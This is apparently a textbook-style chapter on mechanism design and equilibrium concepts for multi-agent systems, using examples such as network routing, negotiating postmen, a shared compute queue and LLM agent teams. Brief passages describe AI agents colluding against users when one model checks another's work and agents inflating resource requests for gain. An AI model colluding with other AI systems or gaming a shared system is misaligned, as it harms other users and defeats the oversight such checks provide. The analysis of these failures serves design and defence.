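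A design that is safe against a lone deviator can also fail when agents' behavior is correlated. Many systems have one agent check another's work. If both run the same model, whatever leads the first to cheat may lead the second to let it pass. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

### What an agent can do

Designers tend to think first of lies, because classical mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants, assumes a trusted centre that collects reports and computes the result. In a network without a centre, the participants also carry the messages and do the computing. Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, illustrate this with computers that must choose the most powerful among them to run a heavy task. An owner who would rather not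 host the task has three ways to interfere:

- *Reporting*: its computer can understate its own power.
- *Message passing*: it can drop or alter the reports it relays for others.
- *Computation*: it can miscalculate who won.

Shneidman and Parkes count a false report as mere reporting only if it is consistent, meaning that some possible computer following the rules would have sent the same messages. Telling one neighbour "fast" and another "slow" is not consistent in this sense, and a proof that reporting truthfully to a trusted centre is best does not cover it.

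A specification is faithful when following it is an equilibrium even for nodes that know each other's private information. This holds if, in the same equilibrium, no node gains by departing from the reporting, message-passing or computation that the specification prescribes. Checking each kind of departure alone can miss profitable combinations. Suppose a computer's owner wants to avoid a task, and neighbours test the computer's speed but send the result onwards through that same computer. Understating the computer's power fails on its own because the test exposes it, and dropping the test result fails on its own if the owner's report was true, but doing both gets the owner out of the task.

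The second result covers deviations that combine reporting, message passing and computation. It shows that a specification is faithful if it meets three conditions. Reporting truthfully to a trusted centre must be best for a node whatever the others report. Passing messages correctly must be best however the node reports and computes, and computing correctly must be best however it reports and passes messages.

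One application is internet routing, where independent networks carry each other's traffic and packets should take the cheapest path. Suppose a path through networks D and C costs 2 per packet, and the alternative through A costs 5. If C declares a cost of 5 instead of its true cost of 1, it loses that traffic to A, but it may earn more on other traffic that still has to pass through it. A scheme by Joan Feigenbaum and colleagues pays networks so that declaring their true costs is their best choice. However, the networks compute the routes and prices themselves, so they could cheat in those computations instead.

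To deter manipulation, Shneidman and Parkes make every neighbour of a node repeat that node's calculations from copies of its messages. A bank compares the results, and if they differ it makes the nodes restart that stage, which they all want to avoid. The proof assumes that the bank is trustworthy, that nodes do not collude, and that the network does not change in the meantime. They also warn that the system could mistake an ordinary breakdown for manipulation and punish it.

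An option can exist in principle but take too much effort to use. Shneidman, Parkes and Massoulié (2004), in *Faithfulness in Internet Algorithms*, point out that changing a command-line setting is easier than editing a configuration file, which is easier than altering a compiled program. They suggest that designers state which parts of a system they assume nobody will modify, such as the firmware of a network card. That assumption is weaker for software that people can share, because one user can modify it and give the result to everyone else, as BitTyrant's developers later did.

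A player's options should include creating false identities wherever joining is easy. In BitTorrent, a user who appears as ten peers gets more of the data that others send at random. The options should always include quitting. A company that could get a payoff of 3.2 from its own machines will leave a queue where complying gives it 3, even if it can't gain by deviating inside the queue.

### What the others can see

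An agent can gain by lying only when other agents can't check the lie. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) studies this with agents that act as postmen and divide up their letters before setting out. Each agent knows only its own letters and cares only about how far it travels. Its saving is the distance it would travel alone minus the distance it travels under the deal, and it refuses any deal with a negative saving. The agents pick the deal with the largest product of savings, break ties by the largest total saving, and toss a coin if deals are still tied.

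In one example, two agents deliver letters along an 8-mile ring road that starts and ends at the post office. Agent 1 has one letter for a house a mile away clockwise and another for a house three miles away anticlockwise. Agent 2 has a letter for the house opposite the post office, four miles away. Working alone, each would travel 8 miles. One trip round the ring delivers all three letters, so honest agents toss a coin to decide who makes it, and each expects to travel 4 miles.

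Now agent 1 hides its nearby letter. It appears to need to travel only 6 miles, so it can plausibly refuse to go round the ring. The only remaining deal that saves any travel gives both declared letters to agent 2, which travels 8 miles. Agent 1 secretly delivers the hidden letter and travels 2 miles.

An agent can also gain by inventing a letter. Suppose both agents have letters for a house 3 miles west and a house 1 mile east. Honest agents toss a coin to decide who travels 6 miles and who travels 2, so each again expects to travel 4. If agent 1 claims to have another letter for a house 5 miles east, agent 2 will not take the eastern side, because that would mean traveling 10 miles instead of the 8 it would travel to deliver its own letters alone. Agent 1 gets the eastern side and travels only 2 miles, turning back after the first house.

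Neither lie helps agent 1 if the agents may only agree on an all-or-nothing deal, in which a coin weighted by the product rule decides who delivers everything. If agent 1 invents the letter, it has a 3/4 chance of doing all the work, which raises its expected distance from 4 miles to 6. It also has a 1/4 chance of having to hand over a letter that does not exist. If it hides the letter on the ring road, it has only a 3/8 chance of making the full trip, but otherwise it still has to deliver the hidden letter. Its expected distance is then 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 miles, slightly more than if it had been honest.

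A third kind of lie is the decoy, an invented letter that the agent can write on the spot if someone asks for it. Whether decoys pay depends on how the costs of tasks combine:

| Type of domain | How costs combine | Example | Lies under all-or-nothing deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately | Letters on any road map, with a return to the post office | Hiding never pays; inventing does not pay if discovery brings a large enough penalty; decoys can pay |
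| Concave | Extra tasks never add more to a large set than to a part of it | Database queries; letters on a map without loops | None pays |
| Modular | The joint cost is the sum of the separate costs minus the cost of the overlap | Faxes, with a fixed cost for each number called | None pays |

Every modular domain is concave, and every concave domain is subadditive. When agents only divide the tasks between them, an agent can gain by hiding one even in a modular domain, so honesty depends on the form of the deal as well as the domain. The agents must also carry out what they agreed, and neither may control the coin.

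The postmen example is also limited because postmen never get in each other's way. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* covers cases where one party's presence can leave the other worse off than it would be alone, such as a couple with one car and two workplaces. The queue is one of these cases because one company's inflated requests delay the other's jobs, so the results in the table don't carry over to it.

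Shaki and colleagues call it the attribution problem when everyone can see that somebody deviated but not who did. In one of their examples, three providers advise planners, burglars and drivers, who each name an accomplice when questioned. Each provider advises 80% of one group and 10% of each of the others. If 1% too many burglars name the planner, any of the three providers could be responsible. In their solution, one provider at a time makes test moves at secret, random moments. If a deviation coincides with a test, the combined shift can be larger than the testing provider could have caused alone, which clears that provider. The method needs many rounds and accurate knowledge of each provider's share of the clients.

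### What each agent is after

An analyst can take an AI agent's payoffs from its training reward, its principal's instructions, or its choices in tests. These sources can give different payoffs, and which to use depends on how a deviation would arise.

The training reward is the right guide to a model's payoffs while training continues. In Piche and colleagues' experiment, the reward predicted the greed that training produced, but not the cooperative behaviour that the models started with. After training ends, the reward no longer acts on the model, which may have learned something that only resembled the reward during training.

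The principal's instructions indicate what the owner might reprogram the agent to do, but they are usually incomplete. For example, "Finish our jobs quickly" does not specify whether the agent should inflate a request. Principals also want different things. Shneidman, Parkes and Massoulié list BitTorrent users who want the fastest download, those who want to avoid uploading, and those who want to stop others from getting the file. A protocol can be stable for one of these groups and not for another, so each group needs its own calculation.

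Tests show what a finished model does, but several sets of payoffs can fit the same choices. Suppose that compliance pays 3 and a tester raises the payoff for over-requesting in steps. The agent still complies when over-requesting pays 4, but switches when it pays 4.5. It may value complying for its own sake at between 1 and 1.5. Or it may care only about its own payoff and believe that the other agent has a 40% chance of deviating along with it. Over-requesting would then be worth 2.8 at the first step and 3.1 at the second, compared with 3 for complying, which fits the choices equally well. Pairing the agent with an unrelated program would separate the two explanations, since only the first predicts that it will keep complying. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, models that cooperated mostly cited their own payoff in their written reasoning and seldom the common good, which supports the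 second kind of explanation. Wording also matters, because some of the models cooperated much less when the score measured differences between the players instead of similarity.

None of this yields exact numbers, and one could object that an analysis built on guessed payoffs proves little. But the conclusion often holds over a wide range of payoffs. Without a charge, over-requesting is the only equilibrium in the queue as long as it pays more than complying against both a complier and an over-requester. The size of the difference is irrelevant. With a charge of 3, sizes do matter, and the analyst can work out how far each estimate could be off before compliance stops being stable:

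| Quantity | Estimate | Compliance is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from over-requesting against a complier, before the charge | 5 | up to 6 |
| Payoff when both comply | 3 | down to 2 |
| Chance that the operator detects an inflated request | 100% | down to 67% |
| Weight the agent gives to the charge, relative to its other payoffs | 1 | down to 0.67 |

Each range assumes that the other estimates are exact. If over-requesting yields 5.6 and mutual compliance 2.5, both numbers are inside their ranges, but over-requesting nets 2.6 after the charge, so compliance fails. It is safer to set the charge for the worst combination that seems plausible. If over-requesting might yield as much as 6, compliance as little as 2.5, and the operator catches 80% of inflated requests, the charge has to be at least 3.5/0.8, about 4.4. But a higher charge does more harm when the operator penalises an honest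 request by mistake.

The weight on the charge is probably the hardest of these to estimate, because it depends on who is choosing. A company that pays the bill gives the charge its full weight. An agent whose developer rewarded it only for finished jobs may give the charge no weight, in which case no charge will deter it. The agent would comply again only after the company noticed the bills and changed it.

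## Choosing which deviations a design must withstand

A Nash equilibrium only ensures that no single agent gains by changing its strategy when it knows how the others will behave. Agents in real systems may know less, react to what others have done, or deviate together. Game theorists have defined other equilibrium concepts for these cases, and a designer has to pick the ones that match what the agents can do. A design that satisfies too weak a concept can still fail in use, but requiring too strong a concept may rule out every design.

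### What agents know about each other

Agents often have private information, such as how much a job is worth to their company. Suppose the cluster's operator auctions a spare machine to two companies every hour. Each company knows only its own value for the machine, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid.

If the other company bids half its value, its bids are spread evenly between 0 and 5, and a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b/5$. A company with value $v$ then has an expected profit of $(v-b) \times b/5$, which is highest at $b = v/2$. It is therefore a Bayesian equilibrium for both companies to bid half their value. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best on average, given its beliefs about the others' private information, if the others keep to their strategies.

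A company that values the machine at 8 bids 4. If it learned that the other company valued the machine at 4 and would therefore bid 2, it would bid just over 2 and gain almost 2 more. In an ex post equilibrium, each agent's strategy remains a best response even if the agent learns everyone's private information, as long as the others keep to their strategies. Shneidman and Parkes' faithful network protocols meet this standard, but if a neighbour miscalculates a route, a node may do better to repeat the mistake than to trigger a restart.

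A dominant strategy is best even then, because it is best whatever the others do. The charge of 3 made compliance dominant in the queue. In the auction, the operator can make truthful bidding dominant by charging the winner the other company's bid. A company's own bid then affects only whether it wins, and by bidding its true value it wins exactly when the price is below that value. If every agent has a dominant strategy, those strategies together form a dominant-strategy equilibrium.

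A designer who knows what the agents believe, for instance because they have all seen the same long record of past auctions, can rely on a Bayesian equilibrium. An ex post equilibrium is safer when agents may spy on each other or when their beliefs are unknown. Dominant strategies are most useful when the other participants are strangers running unknown software.

### Whether anyone would carry out a threat

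Suppose the operator drops the charge and threatens to expel any company that over-requests. If a company complies, it gets 3 and the operator gets 4. If it over-requests and the operator tolerates this, the company gets 5 and the operator gets 2. If the operator expels it, the company gets 0 and the operator gets 1, because it loses a customer's fees.

"Comply" and "expel anyone who over-requests" form a Nash equilibrium, because the company's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 if it deviated, and the operator gets its best payoff without ever acting on the threat. But once a company has over-requested, the operator does better by tolerating it than by expelling it, so a company that works this out will over-request.

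Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such empty threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches when everyone complies. In a game with a fixed end, the analyst can check this by starting with the last decision and working backwards. Here the operator decides last and chooses to tolerate. To make the threat credible, the operator could have offenders expelled automatically by software that it cannot override, or charge a readmission fee high enough that expelling gives it a payoff above 2.

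Any design that depends on punishment needs this check. Salevemula and Pai's algorithm for independent sets passes it only because a node's neighbours lose nothing by aborting.

### A shared signal

Roth (2025), in *Correlated Equilibria*, uses a crossroads to show what agents can gain from a common signal. Two drivers arrive at the same time and get these payoffs:

| | B stops | B goes |
|---|---|---|
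| A stops | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| A goes | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

If neither driver randomises, there are two equilibria, and in each one driver always goes and the other always waits. In a third equilibrium, each driver stops with probability 100/101. Both then get 0 on average, and they crash about once in 10,000 meetings. A traffic light that gives each driver green half the time is better, because each gets 0.5 on average and nobody crashes. Drivers who randomise independently can't produce this pattern.

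The drivers obey the light out of self-interest. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green, so going would cost 100. A driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, so stopping would give up 1. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside device draws a combination of actions $a$ from a known distribution and tells each agent its own part, and no agent gains by doing something else after hearing it. For every agent $i$, every recommendation $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$:

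$$E[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \mid a_i] \ge E[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \mid a_i]$$

A private signal can give drivers a higher average payoff than a traffic light. In a milder crossroads game from the lecture slides *Solution concepts* (2026), drivers who both stop get 4 each, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 5 and leaves the other 1, and a crash gives both 0. A fair light gives each driver 3 on average. Suppose instead that a device picks "both stop", "only A goes" or "only B goes" with probability one third each, and tells each driver only their own instruction. Each driver then gets 3.33 on average if both obey. A driver told to stop considers the other equally likely to stop or go, so stopping and going both give 2.5 on average, and the driver gains nothing by disobeying. But if the drivers could see each other's instructions, a driver who saw that both were told to stop would go, to get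 5 instead of 4.

The queue with a charge of 1.5 has the same structure. If the scheduler lets the agents take turns over-requesting, each gets 1.75 on average, and the private three-way draw raises this to 2.17. Without a charge, no signal helps, because an agent does better by over-requesting no matter what it learns about the other.

A coarse correlated equilibrium requires less, because each agent decides whether to follow the device before hearing its recommendation. Following therefore only has to be best on average. Roth gives an example with three actions. Two agents get 1 each if both play A or both play B, and −1 each if one plays A and the other B. If just one of them plays C, both get 0, and if both play C, they get −1.1 each. A device that recommends AA, BB or CC with equal probability gives each agent 0.3. Ignoring it and always playing A or B gives 0, and always playing C gives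 less than 0, so following is the best commitment. But an agent told to play C would rather play A and get 0 instead of −1.1. The concept therefore suits agents that hand over control in advance, for example by letting a scheduler run all of a day's jobs, but it is too weak for agents that can read each instruction and then refuse. Some simple learning methods also end up at coarse correlated equilibria.

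### How small a gain is tolerable

In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. If the operator charges 1.9 for an inflated request, an agent that over-requests while the other complies gets 3.1 instead of 3, so mutual compliance is a 0.1-equilibrium.

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) justifies tolerating a small gain ε from deviating on the grounds that working out how to get it may not be worth the effort. The paper's protocols need this allowance because they use cryptography, which an agent has a tiny chance of breaking. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives a simple case in which the effort of computing outweighs even a large gain. A player can say whether a number is prime, winning $10 if right and losing $10 if wrong, or stay silent and get $1. The only Nash equilibrium is to answer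 correctly, but if the number is long enough, most people will take the dollar.

The effort needed to deviate is a weak defence when deviators can share the work, as they could with BitTyrant. Small gains also add up, and an agent that submits 10,000 jobs a month would collect the 0.1 on each. Finally, ε limits the deviator's gain but not the other agents' losses. With a charge of 1.9, an agent that deviates gains 0.1, while the complying agent's payoff falls from 3 to 0.

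### Deviating together

Halpern gives an example of a Nash equilibrium in which two agents can gain by deviating together. Each of $n$ players chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, everyone gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get 0. In every other case everyone gets 0. "All choose 0" is an equilibrium because a player who switches to 1 alone gets 0 instead of 1, but any two players who switch together double their payoffs.

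In a strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, no group of any size can benefit all its members by changing their strategies together. The original queue has none, because in its only Nash equilibrium both agents over-request, and each would gain 2 if they switched to compliance together.

That joint switch wouldn't last, because each agent would then gain 2 more by over-requesting again. A coalition-proof equilibrium, as defined by Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, has to withstand only joint deviations that no smaller group of the deviators would want to abandon. Mutual over-requesting is therefore coalition-proof. Halpern's example still isn't, because neither member of the pair would want to go back to playing 0, which would give both a payoff of 0. Coalition-proofness suits agents that can talk but can't make binding agreements. If they can sign contracts, or if one owner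 controls several of them, the designer needs at least a strong equilibrium.

Abraham and colleagues use a still stricter condition. A set of strategies $\sigma$ is $k$-resilient if, for every coalition $C$ of at most $k$ agents and every joint deviation $\tau_C$, no member gains:

$$u_i(\sigma_C, \sigma_{-C}) \ge u_i(\tau_C, \sigma_{-C}) \quad \text{for all } i \in C$$

Unlike strong equilibrium, $k$-resilience rules out deviations that help one member of a coalition and hurt another. Abraham and colleagues want to cover networks in which one participant has hijacked other nodes, threatens them, or pays them to go along. A company that registers three agents is in the same position, since it will accept losses for two of them in exchange for a larger gain to the third. Abraham and colleagues limit coalitions to $k$ members, with Nash equilibrium as the case $k = 1$, because large coalitions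 are hard to form and coordinate. This is less true when one company can register agents freely.

The main example is secret sharing. A dealer splits a secret, such as a decryption key, into shares so that all of them are needed to reveal it. When the agents pool their shares, any one of them can withhold its own, read the others' and be the only one to learn the secret. In the proposed protocol, a trusted mediator hands out fresh shares in every round, but only a fraction α of the rounds contain the real secret. Nobody can tell whether a round is real until all its shares have been revealed, and the agents stop for good as soon as anyone withholds a share.

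Suppose learning the secret together is worth 3 to an agent, learning it alone 10, and never learning it 0. An agent that withholds its share then gets 10α on average, so it gains nothing by withholding if α is at most 0.3. With α at 0.3, the agents need 3.3 rounds on average. The same reasoning applies to any coalition smaller than the whole group, because its members are still missing at least one share. However, the mediator has to know roughly what the secret is worth to the agents. If learning it alone were worth 30, α would have to be 0.1 or less.

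### Agents that deviate without gaining

Resilience protects against agents that deviate to gain, but agents may also deviate because they crash. In Halpern's second example, $n$ agents bargain at a table. If all stay, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is $k$-resilient for every $k$ and gives everyone the highest payoff in the game. But if even one agent leaves, for any reason, the payoff of every agent that stays drops from 2 to 0.

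The mere possibility of failure can break such an equilibrium. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of crashing, any one agent can expect the other 99 to all stay only 37% of the time. Staying is then worth 0.74 on average, so a sensible agent leaves and gets a guaranteed 1. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) builds this possibility into the definition by giving each player a fixed probability of behaving arbitrarily. A safe equilibrium always exists, and it lies between Nash equilibrium, which assumes that all players are rational, and preparing for opponents who only want to do harm.

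Abraham and colleagues define a stricter protection, $t$-immunity. A set of strategies is $t$-immune if no agent that follows it ends up worse off, whatever up to $t$ other agents do. The bargaining equilibrium is not even 1-immune.

$(k,t)$-robustness combines $k$-resilience and $t$-immunity, but its definition has changed between papers. Halpern's 2008 summary requires both properties. The formal definition of 2006 requires that no member of a coalition of up to $k$ agents can gain when the coalition deviates, whatever up to $t$ other agents do. The queue with a charge of 3 shows the difference. Compliance is best for each agent whatever the other does, so it is (1,1)-robust in the 2006 sense. It is not 1-immune, because a complying company's payoff falls from 3 to 0 if the other's agent malfunctions and floods the queue. The charge removes the motive for over-requesting but doesn't protect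 a company from an agent that over-requests anyway. To provide that protection, the operator would have to limit each company's share of the machines.

A trusted mediator makes robust equilibria easier to achieve, and Halpern summarises when agents can replace it by exchanging messages among themselves. Agents who know nothing about each other's payoffs can do this whenever $n > 3k + 3t$, so withstanding pairs of colluders ($k = 2$) and one faulty agent ($t = 1$) takes at least ten agents. Eight are enough if the agents know each other's payoffs and can punish deviation with a response that leaves everyone worse off. With cryptography and a directory of public keys, four agents can replace the mediator approximately.

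### Altruistic, rational and faulty nodes together

Traditional work on fault tolerance divides computers into correct ones, which follow the protocol, and "Byzantine" ones, which may do anything. It needs a limit on the number of Byzantine ones, typically just under a third. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, point out that no such limit is credible when every participant may gain by deviating. A model with only self-interested agents has the opposite weakness, since a single broken machine can upset it. Their model therefore has three types of node:

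- *Byzantine* nodes may deviate in any way, because they are broken, hostile or pursuing some unknown goal.
- *Altruistic* nodes follow the protocol even when deviating would pay.
- *Rational* nodes deviate if and only if this increases their net benefit.

The protocols assume that at most $(n-2)/3$ of the $n$ nodes are Byzantine and that the rest are rational, so they don't rely on altruists. In one intended use, 500 students in a dormitory back up each other's files, and the system can tolerate 166 Byzantine machines and 334 selfish ones. The protocols also assume that a rational node is cautious, meaning that it plans for the maximum number of Byzantine nodes and expects them to behave in whatever way hurts it most.

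Aiyer and colleagues distinguish two standards. Under the stricter one, following the protocol exactly is in every rational node's interest. The looser one lets rational nodes take shortcuts as long as the system's guarantees still hold. The looser standard is often enough for a designer who cares about the service rather than exact compliance, but the designer must still work out which shortcuts the nodes will take.

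In one example, a node should pass on a request but can send a timeout message instead. Nobody can prove that the timeout was unjustified, so a selfish node would send whichever message uses fewer resources. The designers balance the resources the two messages require so that a node has no reason to send the wrong one.

The model counts colluding nodes as Byzantine, which is its weak point for software agents. If the developers of a popular BitTorrent program coordinated its copies for their joint benefit, the colluders could immediately exceed the one-third limit on Byzantine nodes. The model also requires a trusted authority that gives each member one identity, so it does not fit networks that anyone can join.

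### Choosing between several equilibria

A prescribed behaviour can be an equilibrium and still not happen, because the agents settle on a different equilibrium. The standard example is the stag hunt. In one version, two agents can exchange data in an old format or a new one. The old format gives an agent a payoff of 3 whatever the other does. The new format gives each agent 4 if both use it, but an agent that uses it alone gets 0. It is an equilibrium for both agents to use the old format, and also for both to use the new one.

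The new format is payoff-dominant because both agents get more when both use it. The old format is risk-dominant because it has the higher expected payoff (3 against 2) for an agent that thinks the other is equally likely to pick either format. An agent should switch only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will. In a large population whose members meet in random pairs and copy whichever format does better, the new format dies out if its starting share is below 75%.

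Recommending the new format may be enough here, unlike in the queue, because an agent that expects the other to follow the recommendation does better by following it too. The designer can also reduce how much trust this requires. If a converter raises the payoff from using the new format alone from 0 to 2.5, an agent needs to see only a one-third chance that the other will use it, and the new format becomes risk-dominant as well.

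Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, attribute the instability of language-model teams to this kind of problem. Such teams often fail to beat the best of several attempts by a single strong model, and small changes to a prompt can greatly change a team's behaviour. One agent may split the task into parts while another expects a debate, though either approach would work if every agent adopted it. The agents generally share a goal in the tasks tested, so the failures need not involve greed.

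Their remedy adds a reward for randomness to each agent's objective. An agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's expected value and the temperature α sets how random the choice is. In a test game, two agents get 1 each if both choose L, 0.7 each if both choose R, and 0 if they differ. Without this reward, the game has three equilibria, one of them mixed. Once α exceeds about 0.261, only one remains, and the worse convention of both choosing R is gone. At that temperature, each agent chooses L about 97.5% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.95, which is 5% less than if both always chose L.

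But L is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant in that game. In the stag hunt, the same formula favours the worse equilibrium. Above a temperature of about 0.28, the only remaining equilibrium has both agents almost always using the old format. A team with only one equilibrium is predictable, but it can still perform badly. Xie and colleagues saw something similar in planning tasks with many constraints, where failing teams typically settled on a consistent but poor convention.

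Xie and colleagues' experiments support the diagnosis better for some tasks than for others. In a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, removing the randomness term cut the score by 23.5%, from 18.7 to 14.3. The term also encourages exploration during training, so equilibrium selection may not explain the whole drop. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, a three-agent team averaged 78.5% on a single attempt with fixed instructions and 79.8% after training. Equilibrium selection seems to matter most when agents hold different information and have to act on it together. The researchers could check their condition for a unique equilibrium only in Hanabi, because computing it for full-size language models takes too much computation.

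### When every equilibrium is bad

The price of anarchy measures how much a system loses because its members act selfishly, by comparing the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium. In the classic example, which the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920, many drivers travel between two towns by either of two roads. The wide road always takes one hour, while the narrow road takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it.

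The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so in equilibrium everyone uses it and takes an hour. If a planner sent only a fraction $x$ of drivers along it, the average time would be $x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1$ hours. This is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where half the drivers take an hour, half take 30 minutes, and the average is 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is $1/(3/4) = 4/3$. The planner's solution is unstable because each driver on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching.

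Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos later proved that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio for any road network in which delays grow linearly with traffic. The ratio can be much higher when delays grow more steeply. If the narrow road took $x^{10}$ hours, so that it stayed fast until it was nearly full, the ratio would be 3.5. A network operator who knows how delays grow can therefore estimate whether selfish routing is worth fixing.

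For payoffs, the ratio is the best total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. It is 6/2 = 3 in the queue and 8/6 = 4/3 in the stag hunt. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. It is 1 in the stag hunt, so steering the agents to the right equilibrium is enough. In the queue it is still 3 because the only equilibrium is the bad one, so the operator has to change the game.

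### The cost of asking for more

Games often have no solution under demanding concepts. Neither driver at the crossroads has a dominant strategy, and the original queue has no strong equilibrium. Roth lists the main concepts for individual deviators from strictest to least strict: dominant-strategy, Nash without randomising, Nash with randomising, correlated and coarse correlated. Every finite game has an equilibrium of each of the last three kinds, and a computer can always find one of each of the last two efficiently. Halpern notes that a $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium is guaranteed to exist only when $(k,t) = (1,0)$, which is Nash equilibrium.

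Sometimes the demands conflict. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game theory for cryptocurrency security, reports that $(k,t)$-robustness cannot be achieved when nodes have to exchange messages, lose utility by doing so, and might crash. This is because if the system works just as well when a node goes silent, a selfish node can avoid that loss by going silent too.

A designer who finds no solution can accept a weaker solution concept or change the game, for instance by verifying identities to make large coalitions harder to form. Weakening the concept is reasonable only if something outside the game makes it unlikely that agents will attempt the deviations it no longer covers.

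| Concept | What it withstands | When to use it | Always exists in finite games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy | One agent, whatever the others do | Strangers running unknown software | No |
| Ex post | One agent that knows the others' private information, if they comply | Agents may spy, or their beliefs are unknown | No |
| Bayesian | One agent that knows only the odds, if the others comply | Beliefs are known and steady | Yes |
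| Subgame perfect | One agent, at any point in the game | Stability depends on threats | Yes, if agents forget nothing |
| Correlated | One agent that has heard its own instruction | A trusted scheduler sends signals | Yes |
| Coarse correlated | One agent that must commit before hearing it | Agents hand over control in advance | Yes |
| Approximate (ε) | Gains larger than ε | Deviating takes effort that agents can't share | Yes |
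| Strong | Any group whose members all gain | Agents can make binding deals | No |
| Coalition-proof | Groups whose joint deviation would hold | Agents can talk but not bind themselves | No |
| $k$-resilient | Up to $k$ agents, even if only one gains | One owner may control several agents | Only for $k = 1$ |
| $t$-immune | Harm from up to $t$ agents doing anything | Agents may crash or malfunction | No |
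| Altruistic–rational–Byzantine model | Selfish nodes, plus Byzantine ones up to a limit | Members have verified identities and don't collude | No |

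## Measuring how much a deviation would gain

### Checking is easier than finding

Checking whether prescribed strategies form an equilibrium takes far less work than finding an equilibrium from scratch. Suppose two agents have 1,000 options each, and a table gives both payoffs for all million combinations. To check agent A's strategy, a computer works out what each of A's options would earn on average against B's prescribed strategy, takes the highest of these 1,000 averages, and subtracts what A's prescribed strategy earns. The result is A's deviation gain. The computer can ignore random mixtures of A's options, because a mixture earns an average of what its options earn and so can't beat the best of them. Checking both agents takes about two million multiplications, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second.

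Finding an equilibrium in the same table is harder because the agents may randomise. If we knew which options each agent uses, we could work out the probabilities with ordinary algebra, but each agent has about $10^{301}$ possible sets of options. Good algorithms skip most of these sets and solve many tables quickly, but no known algorithm is fast on every table.

The problem belongs to a class called PPAD, which can be defined with a puzzle about a city of one-way streets. Each crossing has at most one street leading in and at most one leading out. A walker starts at a crossing with a street out but none in. The walk can't loop, because some crossing would then need two streets in, so it must reach a dead end. The puzzle is to find a dead end using only a short program that gives the next and previous crossing, in a city that may have $2^{1000}$ crossings. PPAD contains the problems that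 can be translated quickly into this puzzle. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

*Pure-Circuit* (2022) credits the main hardness results for Nash equilibrium to Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and to Chen, Deng and Teng. Chen and Deng showed that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with only two players. NP-complete problems ask whether a solution exists, but Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium does, so the difficulty is in finding one. Papadimitriou told Communications of the ACM that if the usual assumptions about complexity hold, nobody can compute an equilibrium "in the lifetime of the universe". That applies to the hardest large games, while payoff tables with a few dozen options are usually easy to solve.

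The search still matters to a designer who wants to know where else the agents might settle, as in the stag hunt.

### Bounds that relied on a refuted hypothesis

Finding an equilibrium is easier if agents are allowed to gain up to a small amount ε by deviating. For two agents with $n$ options each and payoffs between 0 and 1, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm finds such an ε-equilibrium in roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps for any fixed ε. This is much faster than exponential time, but still takes about $10^{30}$ steps with 1,000 options. Polynomial-time algorithms cited in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) are faster, but they guarantee only that neither agent can gain more than about a third of the payoff range.

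It also matters whether the designer measures ε as an absolute amount or as a fraction of the agent's own payoff. Daskalakis, in *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*, showed that the problem is PPAD-complete again if ε is a fraction. An absolute tolerance of 0.1 is a ninth of the payoff of an agent that earns 0.9, but twice the payoff of one that earns 0.05.

Several attempts to show that $n^{\log n}$ is the best possible running time relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values for $n$ variables can satisfy a list of conditions that mention three variables each. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. In *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^{o(log n)}-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein proved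 that any method substantially faster than $n^{\log n}$ for finding an approximate equilibrium with a good total payoff would refute ETH.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted ETH, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm takes about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps. Braverman and colleagues' theorem is still true, but it no longer gives a reason to think the faster method is impossible, and it doesn't supply the method. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. The new algorithm is also too slow to refute weaker assumptions, such as that 3-SAT takes more than $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps. From that assumption, the same kind of proof should give a slightly weaker bound.

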